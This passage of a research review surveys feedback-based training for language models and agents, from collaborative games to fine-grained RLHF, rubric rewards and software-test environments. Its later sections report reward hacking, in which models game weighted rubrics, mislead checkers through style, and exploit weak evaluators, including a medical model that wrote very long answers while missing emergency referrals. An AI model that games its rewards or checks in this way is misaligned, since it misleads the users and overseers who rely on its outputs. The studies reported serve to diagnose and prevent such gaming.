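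The fifth version learned from additional recorded human games instead of feedback. Over the three rounds for which there was enough data, it did about as well as the full method. A game with feedback was thus about as useful for training as a recorded human game, and needed one paid person instead of two.

Researchers have since adapted LLM agents to individual users. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that within 20 sessions, adapting only the context given to the model raised task success by 4.5–12.9%, and adapting its weights raised it by 4.5–20.9%.

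### Partners with different viewpoints

At Berkeley, Suhr applied learning from a partner's behaviour to spatial descriptions. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) placed a speaker and a listener at different points in a realistic 3D room with three balls. The speaker sees the target ball in blue and must describe its location to the listener, who sees all three balls in red. A description such as "the ball on the left" may fail because the speaker's left can be the listener's right.

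The team collected 2,970 descriptions from people, and human pairs succeeded in 87.6% of scenes. They then had LLaVA-1.5, an open model, describe the target in 200 scenes, and recorded which ball human listeners chose. A correct choice earned a reward of 1. For a wrong choice, the reward was the model's probability of giving the same description for the chosen ball, minus its probability of giving it for the intended one. As in the instruction-writing study, the model could still learn from a misunderstood description, because the description presumably fit the chosen ball better than the intended one.

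One round of this training raised success with human listeners from 58.9% to 69.3%, slightly above the 67.1% of GPT-4o, then a much stronger model. Human speakers reached 90.6% on the same scenes. The average description shrank from 61.1 tokens to 15.6, almost exactly the human length, although the model saw no human descriptions in this training. It also referred to the listener's viewpoint more often. Training on human-written descriptions of the same 200 scenes worked nearly as well, at 68.2%, but required people to write them. Tang and colleagues didn't repeat the cycle, so they couldn't tell whether the gains would level off or the vocabulary would shrink, as happened in CerealBar.

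Neither this task nor CerealBar lets the listener ask a question. Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, including Suhr as last author, observe in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) that fixed roles such as CerealBar's often reduce collaboration to following instructions. They recorded 18 pairs of people talking as they solved puzzles in the video game Portal 2, in which neither player is in charge or knows the solution at the start. The 11.5 hours of speech include requests for clarification, corrections and names that players made up for unfamiliar objects. A more equal AI partner would have to handle such language, but the researchers didn't test one.

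### Teaching people to use software

In most of these experiments, the goal is to finish a task. *DigitalCoach* (Chen, Ji, et al., 2026) tested whether a model can teach a person to do the task alone. Suhr and Amy Pavel jointly supervised the study, which paired 20 experts with 20 novices for 72 coaching sessions in five programs, including Excel and the 3D graphics program Blender. Learners attempted a similar task without help before and after each session. Ten other learners then had 36 sessions with Gemini-3-Flash, which could see their screens.

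Learners with human coaches went from completing 33.5% of the test task to 88.2%, while those with the model went from 13.3% to 45.0%. The model's learners gained less despite having more room to improve, but they started lower, so the two groups may not have been equally able. Human coaches could also draw on the learner's screen, which they did during 27% of their utterances. The model could not, and might do better with the same tools.

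The sessions suggest why people learned less. Learners tended to follow the model's steps passively, and some could repeat the operations without understanding how or why they worked. In the wider comparison, all six models gave more direct instructions and fewer explanations than human coaches did. In the sessions, the model also lost track of what was happening. One learner had to say "I'm done" before it would move on, and another kept hearing the same instruction about a button that didn't exist. Chen and colleagues counted 294 such breakdowns, and in 122 of them the model had misread the screen.

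Even the strongest model in their offline tests, Gemini-3.1-Pro, made little use of the screen. The researchers compared its suggestions with what human coaches had said, and it scored 41.4 out of 100 with both the conversation and screen images, and 41.9 with the conversation alone.

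## Training on marked errors and automatic checks

CerealBar leaders judged one action at a time by pressing a button. Standard RLHF is much less specific because the reward model gives a whole answer a single score. If one sentence in ten is false, a low score doesn't show which one. People also struggle to compare two long answers that have different faults.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, which introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the errors instead. Suhr was the fifth of nine authors.

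### Three kinds of error

The main task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Workers marked three kinds of error, and the team trained a separate reward model for each:

- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, for each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons)
- facts that are wrong or that the passages don't support, for each sentence
- missing information, for the whole answer

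The team chose the first two units by checking where workers agreed. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words but agreed fairly well on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant or a sentence was false.

The relevance and factuality models return +1 for a segment with no error and −1 for one with an error. The completeness model returns a score for the whole answer. During training, each token aₜ (a word or part of one) receives the reward

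rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ)].

Rₖ(x, y, j) is reward model k's score for segment j of answer y to question x, and wₖ is that model's weight. The term 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) equals 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 everywhere else, so each score applies only at the end of its segment.

The last part is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. P is the token's current probability given the text so far, sₜ, and P₀ is its probability under the starting model. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the logarithm of P/P₀ is 0.69, and with a β of 0.1 the token's reward falls by about 0.07. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well.

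Take a version of the paper's own example. Someone asks whether water boils sooner at high altitude, and the model replies: "Water takes longer to boil up there. Its boiling point is lower at altitude." The first sentence is false and the second is true. The paper's weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. If the completeness score is 1, the rewards before the drift penalty are:

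| Reward at the end of | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| Sentence 2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

A single low score would have penalized the true sentence as well as the false one. But the whole answer still earns +0.9 despite getting the question wrong, because the points for the second sentence outweigh the penalty for the first. Later researchers found that this kind of compensation can be seriously harmful.

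### Results on toxicity and question answering

The first experiment varied only where the rewards were placed. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1. In the single-score version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. In the fine-grained version, each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused, so a sentence that raised toxicity from 0.2 to 0.7 received −0.5. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the single score.

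The team took the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each prompt and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with a single score and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The sentence-level version also learned faster and wrote more fluent text.

For question answering, the team first trained T5-large, an older language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then gave feedback on another 2,800 examples. Marking errors took about six minutes per example, the same as comparing outputs for ordinary RLHF, while writing an answer took about fifteen.

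Human judges found fewer errors of each kind with fine-grained training than with ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF reduced factual errors but made the model's answers less relevant and more repetitive than before. Judges rated the fine-grained model's answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%.

The two models were closer on overall quality. Judges preferred the fine-grained model in 30.5% of cases and ordinary RLHF in 24.5%, with 45% tied. Across 200 questions, that is 61 wins to 49, a gap that could easily be chance. The evidence that the fine-grained model makes fewer specific errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gives better answers overall. However, ordinary RLHF had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on exactly this kind of preference.

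### How the weights trade off

Wu and colleagues also changed the relevance weight while keeping the other two fixed. This table's relevance and factuality columns show the share of segments that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
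| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Raising the relevance weight makes the model answer directly and leave out background. Lowering it makes the model draw more on the passages, which adds information and reduces factual errors but also includes irrelevant material. A developer can adjust the weights to suit different readers, but no setting was best on everything.

Removing a reward model had more extreme effects. Without the relevance model, the average answer length rose from 101.8 to 179.3 as the system copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, it gave short, direct answers, ignored the passages and made things up. Without the completeness model, its answers were concise and mostly accurate but left out relevant information.

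Wu and colleagues name three limits. Fine-grained rewards need more computation, though in the question-answering experiment this added only about 1% to training time. Each new task needs its own error categories and units, which takes manual work. The team also controlled annotation quality carefully, whereas ordinary users give messier feedback. This last limit also applies to the realtime CerealBar study.

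### More detailed rewards since 2023

Researchers have since built on the idea that a reward should show where an answer went wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) credits the 2023 study with showing that dense feedback can make RLHF significantly more effective. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes a reward model trained to score short segments of text.

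The approach is harder to apply to reasoning. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports many attempts to reward individual steps, none of which worked. A plausible reward for linear algebra also differed greatly from one for logical inference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding steps that merely look right may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Marked errors may have worked better in question answering because a factual sentence can be checked against a passage, whereas a reasoning step can be true without helping to reach the answer.

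"Dense" can also mean that a reward has many possible values, even if it judges the whole output at once. This matters for GRPO, a popular training method that samples several outputs for a prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. If all the outputs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success probability p and G samples, this happens with probability

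pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a model has a 10% chance of passing a hard prompt (p = 0.1) and makes eight attempts (G = 8), the chance that all eight fail and get the same reward is about 0.43. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries, using a graded reward based partly on experts' criteria. The rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6%. These results support using more detailed rewards, but the study didn't test whether rewards should go to particular sentences.

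#### From fixed categories to checklists

Most recent work replaces fixed error categories with a rubric, a checklist written for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer and another judge whether responses met them. In a test on medical conversations, a model trained with these rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for one trained with a single rating based on a reference answer and 23.9% for one trained with a single rating without a reference answer. Training with rubrics written by people worked about as well, at 34.8%.

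This removes much of the manual work that Wu and colleagues described. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than question-specific ones, which suggests that the three categories Wu and colleagues used were too general for varied questions. However, the best version in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments gave the judge the whole checklist and asked for one overall score, so although the detail helped the judge, the model in training still received a single number.

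A reward for accuracy alone can make answers less complete. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward only for answers in which every claim had support. The share of such answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the score for how much of the required content the answers covered fell from 0.459 to 0.334. A reward for coverage alone raised that score to 0.546 and cut the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%. A weighted mix of accuracy, coverage and relevance improved both measures, to 27.3% and 0.499. Like the model rewarded only for accuracy, the 2023 system left out relevant information when it lacked its completeness model. Without its factuality model, however, the 2023 system gave shorter and less complete answers, whereas the newer model, rewarded for coverage alone, made more than twice as many claims as before.

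#### The case for one strict score

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about factual errors. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, the last author of the 2023 paper, is also a co-author. The team's reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. It reduced the rate of false claims by 39.3%, more than a reward based on the percentage of correct claims did. The model's score on a general chat test fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the percentage-based reward. Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit lets a model gain points through changes of style that mislead the checker.

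This is good evidence against the percentage-based reward, one kind of detailed reward, but it also gave the whole answer a single score, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each false sentence received its own penalty. Wang and colleagues' strict reward was also all-or-nothing, yet it made their model include less in its answers. Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which may partly explain why their model kept nearly all its correct claims.

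#### When good points make up for bad ones

The most serious challenge concerns adding up the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of checklist items. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

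A weighted sum lets a model make up for a missed referral by adding easy advice, as the second sentence about boiling water made up for the first. The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if all of them hold. With this change, the rubric score reached 35.0 and the physician-based score 36.8, which is better than with the ordinary sum but still well below the untrained model's result.

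*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. The trained models gave more complete answers that were less correct, relevant and concise, and judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model. This resembles the 2023 system without its relevance model, so an explicit penalty for irrelevant text might help, but it probably wouldn't be enough, since shortening the medical answers by 42% in the other study didn't restore their quality.

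The checker's accuracy matters too. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with a weak checker, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria newly marked as met early in training and 65% later on. With a stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The 2023 reward models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time, so with much longer training, the model might have learned to exploit their mistakes.

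### Software tests as the check

Programs can check some tasks more reliably than a reward model can. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2024) describes a training environment that uses such checks. Jiayi Pan and Xingyao Wang led the project, and Suhr and Yizhe Zhang jointly supervised it.

SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. Each gives an agent a real problem report and the project's code as it was at the time. The agent edits the code, and tests check whether the problem is gone. Setting up the software took about 200 hours of human work because old versions of a project often need old versions of other packages.

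The team ran agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks and kept 491 attempts that passed the tests. They then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, to imitate those attempts. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a separate set of 500 real software problems, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

The team also used successful and failed attempts to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether an attempt succeeded. When the agent tried each problem 16 times and the verifier chose one attempt, the success rate rose to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of problems, so the verifier often failed to choose a correct attempt when there was one.

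Most of the first gain came from copying stronger models' attempts that passed the tests. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of the trained model's own successful attempts to the training data, its score on another version of the benchmark fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suggested that better training algorithms or a stronger starting model might fix this.

Progress since then has been fast. Within four months, *R2E-Gym* (2025) reported 51% on SWE-Bench Verified with openly available models. As of late 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

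### Models as the check

Many everyday computer tasks have no ready-made tests. For these, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with Suhr as last author, proposes using a model to judge whether an agent did what the user asked. One version gave the screen directly to GPT-4V. Another used a smaller model to describe the screen in words and a language model to judge the description. The main versions agreed with the reference judgements on 74.4% to 82.1% of web tasks and 89.8% to 92.9% of Android tasks.

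The web figures are less impressive than they look because the agent succeeded on only about 15.6% of those tasks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right about 84% of the time. Better evidence comes from using the judgements to improve agents. When the web agent could reflect and retry after being judged to have failed, its success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms, to about 20%. Wrongly rejecting a success did more harm than accepting a failure, because a retry nearly always spoiled the correct result.

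The team also used the judgements to select training examples. After this training, an iPhone agent completed 14 of 52 test tasks, up from 8. It completed 11 when trained on its own attempts without selection, so about half of the gain came from the evaluator. On Android, the agent improved from 15 of 96 tasks to 26, compared with about 19 without selection.

About 36% of the human Android demonstrations that the team checked had failed, so demonstrations were not a safe alternative. But these experiments used the evaluator only for a few retries or to filter training data, so they don't show how reliable it would be if an agent trained against it for long enough to find its mistakes, as happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak checker. The agents and evaluators are also several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

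### Rewarding only the final answer

When a program can check the result exactly, a single reward at the end may be enough. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025), with Suhr again as last author, describes a model trained to split a problem into parts, work on them in parallel and combine the results. The task was to reach a target number using arithmetic on four given numbers. The model learned first from program-generated examples, then from rewards for correct final answers, with no separate reward for dividing the work well. Within the same limit of about 4,000 tokens per line of reasoning, it solved 83.4% of problems, compared with 60.0% for a model that reasoned in a single sequence. The team trained both small models from scratch for this puzzle, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a general-purpose model.
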